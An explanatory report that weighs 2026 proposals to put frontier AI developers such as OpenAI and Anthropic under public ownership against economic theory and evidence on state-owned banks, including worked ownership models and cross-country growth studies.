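# What evidence on state-owned banks suggests about public ownership of frontier AI developers

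## Proposals to put AI developers under public ownership, and why banks are a test

Public ownership means that the state holds equity in a firm, from a small non-voting stake to the whole company. Governments have owned railways, power companies and, in many countries, banks. In 2026 American politicians began to argue about extending public ownership to frontier AI developers, the companies or public bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument centres on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A senator, the president and OpenAI's chief executive have backed quite different versions of the idea.

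No state-owned frontier AI developer has a long enough record to show how one behaves over time. State-owned banks do, and economists have spent decades measuring how they lend, how often their loans fail and who pays when they do. That evidence is the nearest thing to a trial of the proposals now before the American public.

### The proposals of 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has written the most detailed plan. He wants a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Alaska built from its oil revenues, to hold half of every large AI company. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each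 company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of every class. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury for no payment, halving its existing shareholders' ownership. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to pay staff, the Treasury would get a matching number.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability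 and financial solvency, and could do so even against the company's financial interests.

Sen. Bernie Sanders gives two reasons for his proposed fund, shared wealth and democratic control. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, divided among roughly 340 million people. Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, but he conceded that many AI firms are not currently profitable, as Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, so if the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have very little to distribute.

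Critics have focused on how half-ownership would affect the companies and the government. Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the plan would handicap American firms and drive them abroad. Sanders anticipated such moves, and the bill would treat a company that moves its legal home overseas as American if its old shareholders keep most of it or its managers stay. Kimball (2026) raised a harder objection in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, arguing that a government with so much at stake would have every incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill would forbid using the fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue out of general revenue. It would have more reason to do so than it has now, because the public would own half the shares and yearly payments would depend on them.

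Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), an entry in a database of legislation, listed one sponsor and no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

President Donald Trump prefers smaller stakes and has been much vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, and that this would make the public partners in the technology. His former AI adviser David Sacks had attacked the whole idea that morning, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could end in Chinese-style social control, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.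 OpenAI's internal projections showed losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and Lichtenberg argued that taking a stake in firms that lose so much would amount to a bailout. In an interview with TIME published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asked about taking shares in them, he said: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

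OpenAI itself has encouraged this. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched Trump the idea of handing over shares, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake and, as The Decoder summarised it, hold long-term assets across AI companies and the broader economy. A critic at Tech Policy Press fairly complained that the mechanisms were vague, since such a fund could hold 1% of an AI company or 30%. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5%, though a person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary", in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted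 that Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining. Both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. Altman also met Sanders and supported the principle but refused the 50%, according to Hajdari, in *Public ownership of AI?*.

The main objection to a small stake is that it would bias the government as a regulator. Axios pointed out that an administration with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in any decision to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, according to an earlier Axios article, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The worry is real but easy to overstate, because the federal corporate tax already takes 21% of profits, which gives the Treasury a larger claim on a profitable developer's earnings than a 5% stake would add. Unlike the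 tax, however, shares tie the government to particular companies, and their price moves on the day a regulator announces a decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested paying for income support through taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, which would spread some of the wealth without giving the state shares in any one firm.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator), argues for full nationalisation if investors give up on the two companies. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the companies can make money for long, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and because open-source and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. They would have the government split each company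 in two. Research and product work would go to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the computing side would run like a public water or power utility. They expect models that are more open and answerable to the public, and less waste from rival firms repeating each other's training runs. They also hope the staff would return to the founding aim of developing AI safely. Existing investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would fall to civil-service levels.

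Most readers who commented on the essay were hostile. One objected that the government already runs a $1.9 trillion deficit and that somebody would buy the failed companies' assets anyway. Others distrusted the administration that would be in charge. The pay proposal looks like the weakest part, since Schneier and Sanders call the staff the companies' great asset and accept that some would leave for private rivals. Their recommendation is in effect a promise to rescue the companies if they fail, and the history of banking offers plenty of evidence about such promises.

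Outside the United States, the usual argument for public ownership is security, meaning not depending on foreign suppliers. Hajdari reported that Britain set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for this reason in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies.

### How much of a firm the state can own

These plans sit at different points on a range, and the size of the stake matters less than the powers that come with it.

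| Form of ownership | What the state gains | Nearest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake without votes, or too small for votes to matter | Dividends and any rise in the share price | OpenAI's reported 5% offer |
| Stake with real votes or a veto | Power to block decisions, sometimes to name directors | The Sanders bill |
| Majority | Power to choose the board, and so the chief executive | No main proposal |
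| Full ownership | Complete control, with no private shareholders | Schneier and Sanders, if the firms fail |
| New public developer | A public laboratory beside private ones | Public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore |

Nationalisation, the transfer of a private firm to majority or full state ownership, begins in the third row. The Sanders bill stops just short of it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat any ordinary resolution but would need some private support to pass one. The exception is a company that underpaid the tax, which would owe 60% of its equity. A government can also hold a veto with almost no equity through a "golden share", a special share whose holder can block certain listed decisions. The Trump administration already holds golden shares in some firms outside AI.

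A state can influence a company as its regulator, its customer or its owner. A regulator writes rules for every firm in an industry and punishes those that break them. It takes no share of the profits, and it can act only on what the rules cover and its inspectors can detect. A government customer can require safety tests or security clearances in its contracts, but a supplier that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. An owner with enough votes can decide matters that no rule or contract mentions, such as how many people work on safety or whether to delay a release because the engineers are uneasy about it. Public ownership therefore gives the state more control than regulation or procurement does, but it also gives the state a share of the firm's earnings and so a reason to use that control for profit. Economists disagree over which effect is stronger, and over whether politicians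 would use the control well.

### What a bank does

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, and lends the money to borrowers who repay it over years. It earns money mainly from the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays.

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100. Deposits supplied 92 of that and the owners supplied the other 8, which bankers call capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners absorb the loss, capital falls to 3 and depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the capital is gone and the bank owes its depositors 2 more than it has. Capital is therefore a thin cushion, and in this example a loss of 8% on the loans would use it up.

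Trouble at a bank usually builds slowly. Supervisors usually class a loan as non-performing once payments are at least 90 days overdue, and the share of such loans is the standard measure of how badly a bank has lent. A bank can keep this share artificially low for a while by lending failing customers more money to pay the interest on their old debt, a practice known as evergreening.

If depositors suspect a shortfall, they rush to withdraw, and a bank that has made long-term loans cannot pay them all at once. One bank's collapse can frighten depositors at others, and firms lose credit when the banks they rely on fail. Governments therefore guarantee deposits, and in a crisis they often also put new capital into the bank, which is called a recapitalisation.

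A guarantee prevents panics, but it also changes which risks are worth taking for a bank's owners. Suppose the bank above has only 2 of capital left, and its owners can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 12 with equal odds. On average the bet loses 1. If it wins, the owners have 12. If it loses, they have nothing, and the state covers the remaining shortfall of 10. The average value of the owners' holding therefore rises from 2 to 6, at an average cost to the state of 5, so they have good reason to take a losing bet. In principle, state ownership should remove this temptation, because the owner is also the guarantor. But a minister may be praised for the lending while a later government pays for the losses.

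### Why banks are a useful test

State ownership of banks is common enough to study. Hajdari notes that France took over its four largest commercial banks in the years around the end of the Second World War, along with gas, electricity and coal. India nationalised most of its large private banks in 1969 and 1980, and its state-owned banks still compete with private ones. Researchers can therefore compare state-owned and private banks that lend in the same district under the same regulator. A lasting difference between them may be an effect of ownership, but governments may also have chosen to own weaker banks or given them harder customers.

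Bank failures also hurt depositors, taxpayers, and firms that lose access to credit, none of whom had a part in the decisions. Harm to outsiders is likewise why safety is part of the debate about AI developers. In both industries, outsiders have trouble judging how much care went into the product. A depositor cannot tell a well-checked loan from a careless one when the bank makes it, just as a user cannot see how thoroughly a developer tested a model. Economists call such a feature unverifiable quality when nobody can write it into an enforceable contract.

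State-owned banks have also left more data than most other state-owned industries. Banks publish accounts, supervisors collect data from every branch, and in some countries a central register lists each loan with its borrower, its terms and whether the borrower repaid. Researchers can match those loans to election dates or to changes in the bank's ownership.

Three questions about a publicly owned AI developer matter most here. Would it have stronger or weaker safety incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties that lead a developer to prevent its systems from harming others? Would it have a larger or smaller risk appetite, meaning the chance of serious loss it accepts in pursuit of its aims? And would it be more accountable, so that when something went wrong outsiders could find out who had decided what and hold them responsible?

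Bank studies measure lending, defaults, profits, costs and the size of public rescues, not risk appetite, safety incentives or accountability in the sense that matters for AI. Default rates are a reasonable stand-in for risk appetite, although a recession or an order to lend to poor farmers can also raise them. The stand-in for safety incentives is weaker. Checking borrowers properly and reporting bad loans honestly are about the closest a bank comes to testing a model before release and publishing the results. The loss on a loan also can't exceed the loan, whereas nobody can set such a limit on the harm from an advanced AI system. The comparison should hold best for accountability, because ministers, auditors and parliamentary committees would supervise a state-owned developer much as they already supervise state-owned banks.

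## What economic theory predicts when the state owns a firm

Economists disagree about what governments do with the firms they own. Some expect governments to fund useful projects that private investors neglect. Others expect them to use the firms to win votes. Still others think the intentions of ministers matter less than the weak incentives of the managers they appoint. Each theory implies something different about whom a state-owned bank lends to and how many of its loans fail.

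### The development view

On the development view, governments own firms to fund socially valuable projects that markets neglect. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer's *Government Ownership of Banks* traces this view to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's 1962 work on European industrialisation. Private banks financed much of German industry in the late nineteenth century. In Russia, Gerschenkron argued, capital was scarce, the public distrusted business, and fraudulent bankruptcy was so common that no bank could safely lend for long periods, so in the 1890s the government financed industry itself. He admitted that its officials were often incompetent or corrupt and wasted a great deal, but he still judged the policy a great success. The development economist W. Arthur Lewis had argued in 1950 that governments should own banks to steer strategic industries through finance.

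Later versions of the theory start from market failure, meaning that private decisions leave out costs or benefits that fall on other people. A private bank has no reason to count the wider gains from a borrower's research, or the harm to the economy when every bank cuts lending in a recession. In *A Reappraisal of State-Owned Banks*, Micco, Panizza and Levy Yeyati (2007) worked out how public banks should behave if they exist to correct such failures. They should lend to farmers, to research-heavy industries such as pharmaceuticals and to industries that take years to become profitable, such as aerospace. They should also lend more in recessions and mostly avoid lending to firms that can borrow elsewhere. Countries with more state banking should later have faster productivity growth, a prediction that La Porta and colleagues tested across 92 countries and rejected.

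Gerschenkron's own case, Russia, has held up better. *Financing late industrialisation* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) estimates the effect of public credit from the distances between Russian factories and State Bank branches. Factories with better access to a branch grew faster in revenue, mechanisation and output per worker. The effect was larger in regions with few commercial banks, as his theory predicts.

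That condition does not fit frontier AI very well, since private investors have so far been willing to cover OpenAI's large losses. A development argument for state ownership of an AI developer has to rest on something else that investors neglect, and safety research is the obvious candidate.

### The political view

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Shleifer and Vishny assume that politicians want to stay in office. On this political view, politicians use state-owned firms to supply favours, and ministers knowingly tolerate the firms' inefficiency. In Greece, ordinary employees of state firms, as well as top managers, lost their jobs after a change of government. Italy's state steel company built plants near Naples that never made anything and existed only to pay wages. Crédit Lyonnais, a large French state bank, lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist party.

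In their model, a politician and a firm's manager bargain over L, the number of workers the firm does not need, and T, the net subsidy it gets from the Treasury. The politician's payoff is B(L) − C(T). B is the value of the votes the extra jobs bring, and C is the political cost of extracting the subsidy, which is usually less than the subsidy because the money is the public's. The manager, who acts for the private shareholders, gets απ + T − wL, where π is the firm's profit before the extra hiring, α is the share of profit in private hands and w is the wage.

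If the politician and the manager can also bribe each other freely, ownership makes no difference. A politician who controls the firm loses a bribe from the manager for each unneeded worker he insists on hiring, while a manager who controls it loses a payment from the politician for each one he refuses to hire. Either way, they add jobs until the votes from one more are worth only its wage to the politician, and taxpayers have no say in the bargain.

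Without bribes, the outcome depends heavily on who controls the firm. A politician who sets employment will make the firm hire until it earns no profit. Selling its shares to private investors then makes matters worse, because he can add surplus workers at the shareholders' expense and no longer needs to fund them with a subsidy that would hurt him politically. If the manager sets employment, the Treasury's share of the profits has no effect on hiring or subsidies. Shleifer and Vishny add the exception that when voters object to subsidies for profitable firms, increasing private investors' share of the profits does lead those firms to shed surplus workers.

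For the 2026 proposals, the model implies that a 5% stake without votes would change little about how OpenAI is run, whereas half the votes could change a lot. The model doesn't show whether a government that owned shares would regulate OpenAI leniently, because it assumes politicians use regulation to extract jobs or bribes from firms, not to protect the public.

For banks, the political view predicts that loans will go to supporters and to districts that politicians want to win, on easier terms than those borrowers would get elsewhere. Lending should also follow the electoral calendar. Many of the funded projects should be poor, so state lending should crowd out better private investment and reduce productivity.

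### Weak incentives and soft budgets

The agency view accepts that governments mean well and blames management for the problems of state ownership. The manager of a state-owned bank has several aims, such as helping small firms, developing poor regions and avoiding losses, most of which nobody can measure. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, explains that managers therefore have little to gain from working hard and may instead use the bank's resources to improve their own prospects, for instance by securing a later job in the private sector. On this view, credit goes broadly to the right borrowers, but the bank is slow and costly, and its staff check applications badly. Its failures should not be particularly linked to elections.

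Low profits are consistent with all three views, as Sapienza points out. A state-owned bank might earn little because it serves the public, because its managers are idle or because it steers money to politicians' friends. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at who received individual loans and when.

Weak incentives can also do some good. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the amount lent, for example, has an incentive to rush the checks on borrowers. Micco and colleagues apply this to public banks and conclude that a highly profitable one may have failed, because pressure for profit can lead its managers to copy private banks and drop the mission that justified public ownership. The Sanders bill would create a similar pressure,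 since its annual payments to citizens would depend on company dividends.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a different problem in the state firms of socialist countries, which he called the soft budget constraint. Managers who expect the state to cover their losses have less reason to avoid them. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the large literature that grew from the idea.

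The state can end up financing a loss-making project without being foolish or corrupt. Suppose a state-owned bank lends 10 to build a factory, which then turns out to need another 10 before it can produce anything. The finished factory will repay 12, and the unfinished one is worthless. Lending the second 10 is sensible because it brings back 12, but the whole project costs 20 and returns 12. A borrower who foresaw the second loan had little reason to plan carefully before taking the first. A private bank faces the same choice, but it has limited capital and can go bankrupt, so its threat to refuse the second loan is much more credible than that of a lender backed by taxpayers.

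For banks, this predicts evergreening, repeated recapitalisations and looser lending. Lending can loosen long before any rescue because expecting one is enough, and studies of government guarantees have tested this effect directly. Private firms can also have soft budgets if governments think they are too important to fail. Public ownership therefore matters here only to the extent that it makes a rescue more likely, as Kimball feared the Sanders fund would.

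### Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of quality

A well-meaning government could leave a firm in private hands and control it through contracts or rules. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when government ownership would be better. Their main example was prisons. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, has 463 standards. These are detailed on calories and the time between meals but vague on the use of force and the quality of guards, which matter more.

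Private prison contractors had room to save money. ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the federal immigration service after underbidding a rival. It hired former warehouse guards, as its contract allowed. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to inmates and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the state suspected that reporting practices differed.

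In the model, a manager runs a facility and chooses how much effort to put into two things. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but damages quality by b(e). Quality effort i produces an improvement worth β(i), after its running costs. The government and the manager can both see what happens to quality, but neither can prove it to a court, so no contract can cover it. Society wants the largest possible value of

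c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

Ownership decides who must agree to a change that the contract does not mention. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps all the savings, and the public bears the damage. He cannot make the government pay for a better service than it ordered, however, so he has to negotiate, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore maximises

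c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage enters the bargain along with the saving. But the government could replace him and still keep part of the benefit of his ideas. The share it would lose without him is λ, which runs from 0 for a manager whom anyone could replace to 1 for one whom nobody could. He gets half of that share, so he maximises

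(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

A private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A public manager cuts costs too little and improves quality no more than the private owner would. Private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse.

### A worked example

Let c = 8√e, β = 8√i and λ = 1/2. Suppose first that cost-cutting does moderate damage, b = 4√e. The private owner cuts costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit, which happens at e = 16. This saves 32 but takes 16 of effort and destroys quality worth 16, so society gains nothing from the cost-cutting. He also puts i = 4 of effort into quality, which adds quality worth 16, so the total net gain is 12.

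The public manager receives a quarter of every net gain, so he stops at e = 0.25 and i = 1, for a total of 1.75 + 7 = 8.75. Private ownership is better because the public manager's low effort on quality reduces the total by more than the private owner's haste does.

If the damage rises to b = 7.5√e, the private owner behaves as before, because he does not take the damage into account. He now does 30 of damage to save 32, and spends 16 on effort.

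| | Cost-cutting effort e | Quality effort i | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate damage, b = 4√e** | | | |
| Best for society | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Private owner | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Public manager | 0.25 | 1 | 8.75 |
| **Severe damage, b = 7.5√e** | | | |
| Best for society | 0.06 | 16 | 16.06 |
| Private owner | 16 | 4 | −2 |
| Public manager | 0.004 | 1 | 7.03 |

The two forms of ownership break even when the damage is about 5√e. (Hart and colleagues assume that each extra unit of cost-cutting does at least as much damage as the one before. The square root breaks that assumption and keeps the arithmetic short, and the best choices remain well defined because the net saving still flattens out as effort rises.)

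The amount of damage above which public ownership is better depends heavily on λ. If nobody could replace the manager (λ = 1), that threshold would be about 2.7√e. If anyone could replace him (λ = 0), he would make no effort under public ownership, and the threshold would be 7√e. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, which helps the case for a public developer. But the civil-service salaries that Schneier and Sanders propose would stop researchers from bargaining for a share of what they create, which in the model has much the same effect as λ = 0.

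### Safety work as unverifiable quality

For an AI developer, cost-cutting effort means haste, in the form of shorter tests, smaller safety teams and earlier releases. The savings include the revenue from reaching the market first. The damage b is the loss of safety that no regulator or customer could prove, and the quality effort i is safety research. On this reading, the choice between public and private ownership should depend on how much of this damage haste causes.

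Regulation has the same problem, because any regulatory policy is in effect an incomplete contract, as Hart and colleagues note. Better testing standards would reduce b, the quality lost through cost-cutting, and so weaken the case for public ownership. In *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), Shleifer was more confident in such remedies. He argued that contracts and regulation can meet many social goals, and that competition, reputation and non-profit suppliers further strengthen the case for private ownership.

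Hart and colleagues applied the same test to other public services, and an AI developer resembles two for which they reached opposite conclusions. They would leave weapons manufacture private, because innovation matters a great deal and a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They would keep the armed forces public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could use them to extort the country. A government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but it could act against a contractor only after a breach of contract, which might be too late. AI developers also need to innovate, but nobody can yet write a complete specification for the safety of their systems. The argument about the armed forces becomes relevant if those systems grow powerful enough to be used as a threat.

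Some of the model's assumptions favor private developers. It treats the government as the only buyer, one that pays half the value of any improvement in quality. A company that sells subscriptions has no buyer who pays for safety that customers cannot see. If the private owner in the example earned nothing for quality, he would do no work on it, and public ownership would be better once damage passed about 0.85√e instead of 5√e. Hart and colleagues also rule out cost-cutting that destroys more than it saves, which is what people fear from a reckless AI release. With b = 10√e, the surplus would be −12 under private ownership and 7 under public ownership, because the public manager would cut no costs.

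Competition strengthens the case for private ownership. When customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, private firms do exactly what society wants, because every loss of quality lowers the price they can charge. AI customers can judge whether a model is useful, so private developers have good reasons to improve usefulness. Safety is harder for customers to judge, just as patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on care, and an unsafe model might also harm people who are not customers.

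### Whether the state wants quality

These arguments assume that the government pursues society's interests. The political view rejects this assumption. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that state firms in Russia, Romania and East Germany were often among the worst polluters, although pollution is a standard example of the harm to outsiders that public ownership is supposed to prevent. Those governments had enough control over the firms to limit pollution but used it for other purposes.

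If the minister in the worked example cares only about savings and will pay nothing for quality, whoever owns the firm, the public manager chooses e = 1 and does no quality work. The surplus falls from 8.75 to 3 with moderate damage, and from 7.03 to −0.5 with severe damage. Under a private owner facing the same minister, the surplus would be 0 with moderate damage and −14 with severe damage. Public ownership is still better, but only because public managers gain so little from cutting corners. A minister who could order them to hurry would remove that protection, and if he ordered as much haste as the private owner chose, the public firm's results would be equally bad.

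Ministers might give an AI developer such an order because an election is approaching, because they want to stay ahead of China or because they are concerned about the size of the annual payment to voters. The Sanders bill tries to guard against this by requiring the fund's directors to promote public safety even at the company's expense. But a court would struggle to tell whether they had done so, for the same reason that no contract could have required it. Voters can't easily tell either, because they see a new product or a cheque but not that a test was skipped, so a minister who insists on careful testing gets little credit for it.

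The model also assumes that the minister can see the damage, even if he cannot prove it. A warden's superiors can notice that the guards are untrained, but safety problems in an AI model may be hidden even from the developer's own engineers. A government has to rely on what those engineers report.

Bad government does not always strengthen the case for private ownership, however. Hart and colleagues argue that a corrupt politician prefers to privatise a firm, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe than someone who only wants to manage it, while a politician who rewards supporters with jobs prefers to keep it. Laziness also counts against privatisation, because lazy officials write bad contracts and fail to enforce them, as the immigration service did with ESMOR. A state too weak to run an AI developer well may also be unable to regulate a private one.

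Banks allow a partial test of whether ministers value the quality of a state-owned firm's work, because repayments eventually show how carefully a bank lent. If ministers do, state-owned banks should lend to borrowers whom private banks neglect, and still lend carefully. If ministers mainly want votes, lending should rise before elections, and more of the loans made then should go bad.

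## Comparisons across countries of growth, productivity and crises

The broadest tests of these theories compare whole countries to see whether those with more state banking later grew faster, as the development view predicts, or had slower productivity growth, as the political view predicts. La Porta and colleagues were the first to make this comparison systematically, in 2002, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund cited their findings when urging governments to sell state-owned banks. Later researchers have found that the results depend on the period, the countries and the method.

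### Measuring the state's share

La Porta and colleagues took the ten largest banks in each of 92 countries and looked up who owned them. They included development banks, which governments set up to finance long-term projects, but left out central banks, postal banks and investment banks. For each bank, they multiplied every shareholder's stake by the fraction of that shareholder that the government owned, and added the results. South Korea's government, for example, owned 47.9% of the Bank of Korea, which owned all of Korea Exchange Bank, so the state's share of that bank was about 48%.

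They then averaged the state's share across the ten banks, weighting each bank by its assets. If a country had a fully state-owned bank with assets of 300 and a private one with assets of 100, the state's share would be 75%.

By this measure, the state owned 59% of the big banks' assets in the average country in 1970 and 42% in 1995, after many governments had sold their banks. The state's share fell from 100% to 85% in India and from 52% to 36% in Germany. It was zero in the United States and Britain in both years.

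Counting only the ten largest banks tends to overstate the state's role, because state-owned banks are usually large. La Porta and colleagues put the state's share in Mexico in 1995 at 35%. Micco and colleagues, who counted all commercial banks and left out development banks, put it at 5%.

### Slower growth through lower productivity

The main result links the state's share of bank ownership in 1970 to growth in income per person between 1960 and 1995. Among countries that started equally rich, ten percentage points more state ownership was associated with annual growth 0.23 percentage points lower. Over 35 years, a gap of that size would leave income about 8% lower.

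The gap narrowed as La Porta and colleagues controlled for other differences between countries. It was 0.20 points after they controlled for schooling. When they added measures of government distortion, such as high inflation, a black market in foreign currency or a large role for state-owned firms, it averaged about 0.13 points, and in half of these tests it was small enough to be due to chance. They argued that 0.13 might be too low. On the political view, politicians who own banks also distort the economy in other ways, so controlling for those distortions could remove part of the effect of state bank ownership.

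Growth is measured from 1960 but ownership from 1970, and six countries, including India, nationalised banks in between. Dropping those six, or starting the growth period in 1970, did not change the conclusions.

State ownership of banks did not seem to reduce saving or investment. Growth was lower because productivity grew more slowly. Productivity growth here means the growth left after subtracting the contribution of extra machinery and, in some versions, extra schooling. It was roughly 0.1 percentage points a year lower where state ownership was ten percentage points higher. Countries with more state ownership therefore invested about as much as others but got less growth from it, as the political view predicts.

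The agency view predicts much the same, since a bank whose staff check applications badly will also finance poor projects. La Porta and colleagues compared the political view only with the development view, and two further findings favored the political view. Private credit grew more slowly where the state owned more of the banks. Less democratic countries also had more state ownership than democratic ones with similar incomes. If governments owned banks for the public's benefit, they should face more pressure to do so where people can vote.

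### Cause or symptom

One objection is that governments may create state banks because credit markets work badly, and that the bad markets, rather than the banks, slow growth. *State-Owned Commercial Banks* (Panizza, 2021) sets out a model of this, adapted from work by the economist Dani Rodrik.

Suppose a country would produce 100 if its credit market worked perfectly, and that a failing market costs it a fraction θ of this. State banks with a share s of the market remove the same share of the loss, but they cost 50s² to run, because waste grows faster than the banks do. Output is then

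100 × [1 − θ(1 − s)] − 50s².

With these numbers, a government that cares only about output chooses s = θ. The table compares two such governments, one with a mild market failure and one with a severe failure.

| | Mild failure (θ = 0.2) | Severe failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of banking | 20% | 60% |
| Output with state banks | 82 | 58 |
| Output without them | 80 | 40 |

State banking raises output in both countries, and by much more in the poorer one. A researcher who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that it reduces output.

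Proof that politicians abuse state banks also does not by itself show that a country would be better off without any. In the model, if vote-seeking politicians in the second country expanded the state banks to 90% of the market, output would be 53.5, which is lower than 58 but still much higher than 40.

Micco and colleagues similarly objected that every theory of state ownership can explain why countries with poor institutions, low incomes and little private credit have more state banks. Ownership also changes slowly, so even when it is measured at the start of the period, an older weakness could have produced both the state banks and the slow growth. The sample included former socialist countries, where state ownership of banks had been the rule, although La Porta and colleagues reached the same conclusions without them. When Micco and colleagues looked at the 1990s, the link between state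 ownership and private credit was often positive, though rarely statistically significant. They concluded that recent criticism of public banks rested on "inconclusive cross-country evidence".

Andrianova, Demetriades and Shortland (2009), in *Is Government Ownership of Banks Really Harmful to Growth?*, reanalysed the original data, taking the quality of institutions into account. The growth gap associated with ten points of state ownership fell from 0.20 to 0.11 when they added a rating of each country's bureaucracy. It fell to 0.09 when they added a rating of how well the law protects private property, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

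The difference between the estimates matters for policy. The World Bank's *Finance for Growth* (2001) suggested that Bangladesh, where the state owned all the large banks, would have grown about 1.4 percentage points a year faster with an average level of state ownership. The main estimate by La Porta and colleagues implies a gain of about 1 point, and the estimate that allows for property rights implies 0.4.

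Andrianova and colleagues see state banks as a symptom of weak institutions. An earlier paper, *Government Ownership of Banks, Institutions, and Financial Development* (Andrianova, Demetriades and Shortland, 2006), models depositors who choose between state and private banks. In the model, savers prefer state banks where the law does not reliably make private banks honour their deposits. In the countries where this protection is weakest, selling the state banks would only drive savings out of the banking system.

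Körner and Schnabel (2010), in *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, noted that this correction relies on ratings of institutions from late in the period. The bureaucracy rating, for instance, averages the years 1982 to 1995, while growth is measured from 1960. If state banking slowed growth and slow growth left a country with a worse civil service, adding the rating would hide some of the harm from state banking. The true effect in this data could therefore lie anywhere between the original estimate and the corrected one.

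Andrianova and colleagues also found that the relationship reversed in later data. Across 118 countries between 1995 and 2007, ten percentage points more state ownership was associated with annual growth about 0.32 percentage points higher. They suggested that managers of private banks were making risky bets with other people's money instead of financing productive firms. But they warned that the period was short. The effect was also less than half as large among the 80 countries with data on education, mainly because that group excluded many poor countries.

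### Where the harm appears

The original study already contained signs that the average hid large differences between countries. La Porta and colleagues divided their sample by how well countries protected property. In the half with weaker protection, ten percentage points more state ownership of banks went with growth 0.26 points lower. In the other half, growth was 0.08 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. In their conclusion, they stressed that the harm was no weaker in less developed countries but did not mention that it was much weaker in developed ones.

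Körner and Schnabel made this variation their subject. They studied 78 countries between 1970 and 2007 and let the effect of state ownership depend on financial development, which they measured by private credit as a share of GDP. In their simplest version, ten points more state ownership changed annual growth by

−0.17 + 0.51 × (private credit ÷ GDP)

percentage points. The effect is negative where credit is scarce and disappears once private credit reaches about a third of GDP. The median country in 1970 was at 22%, where the estimated harm was already too small to distinguish from zero. In countries with very deep credit markets, such as Germany and Norway, the estimate was positive.

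They then added political institutions. State ownership did the most damage where credit was scarce and politicians faced few checks, with a loss of more than 0.2 points a year for every ten points of ownership. Either deep credit markets or strong institutions seemed enough to remove the harm. Well-run private competitors and trained bank staff can raise standards at state banks, and a free press and honest officials make it harder for a minister to steer loans to friends.

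For countries with both deep credit markets and strong democratic institutions, including the United States, the estimates were slightly positive but could be due to chance. For India, the estimated effect was close to zero based on its democratic institutions, but a loss of 0.05 to 0.09 points based on its control of corruption, though this loss could also be due to chance.

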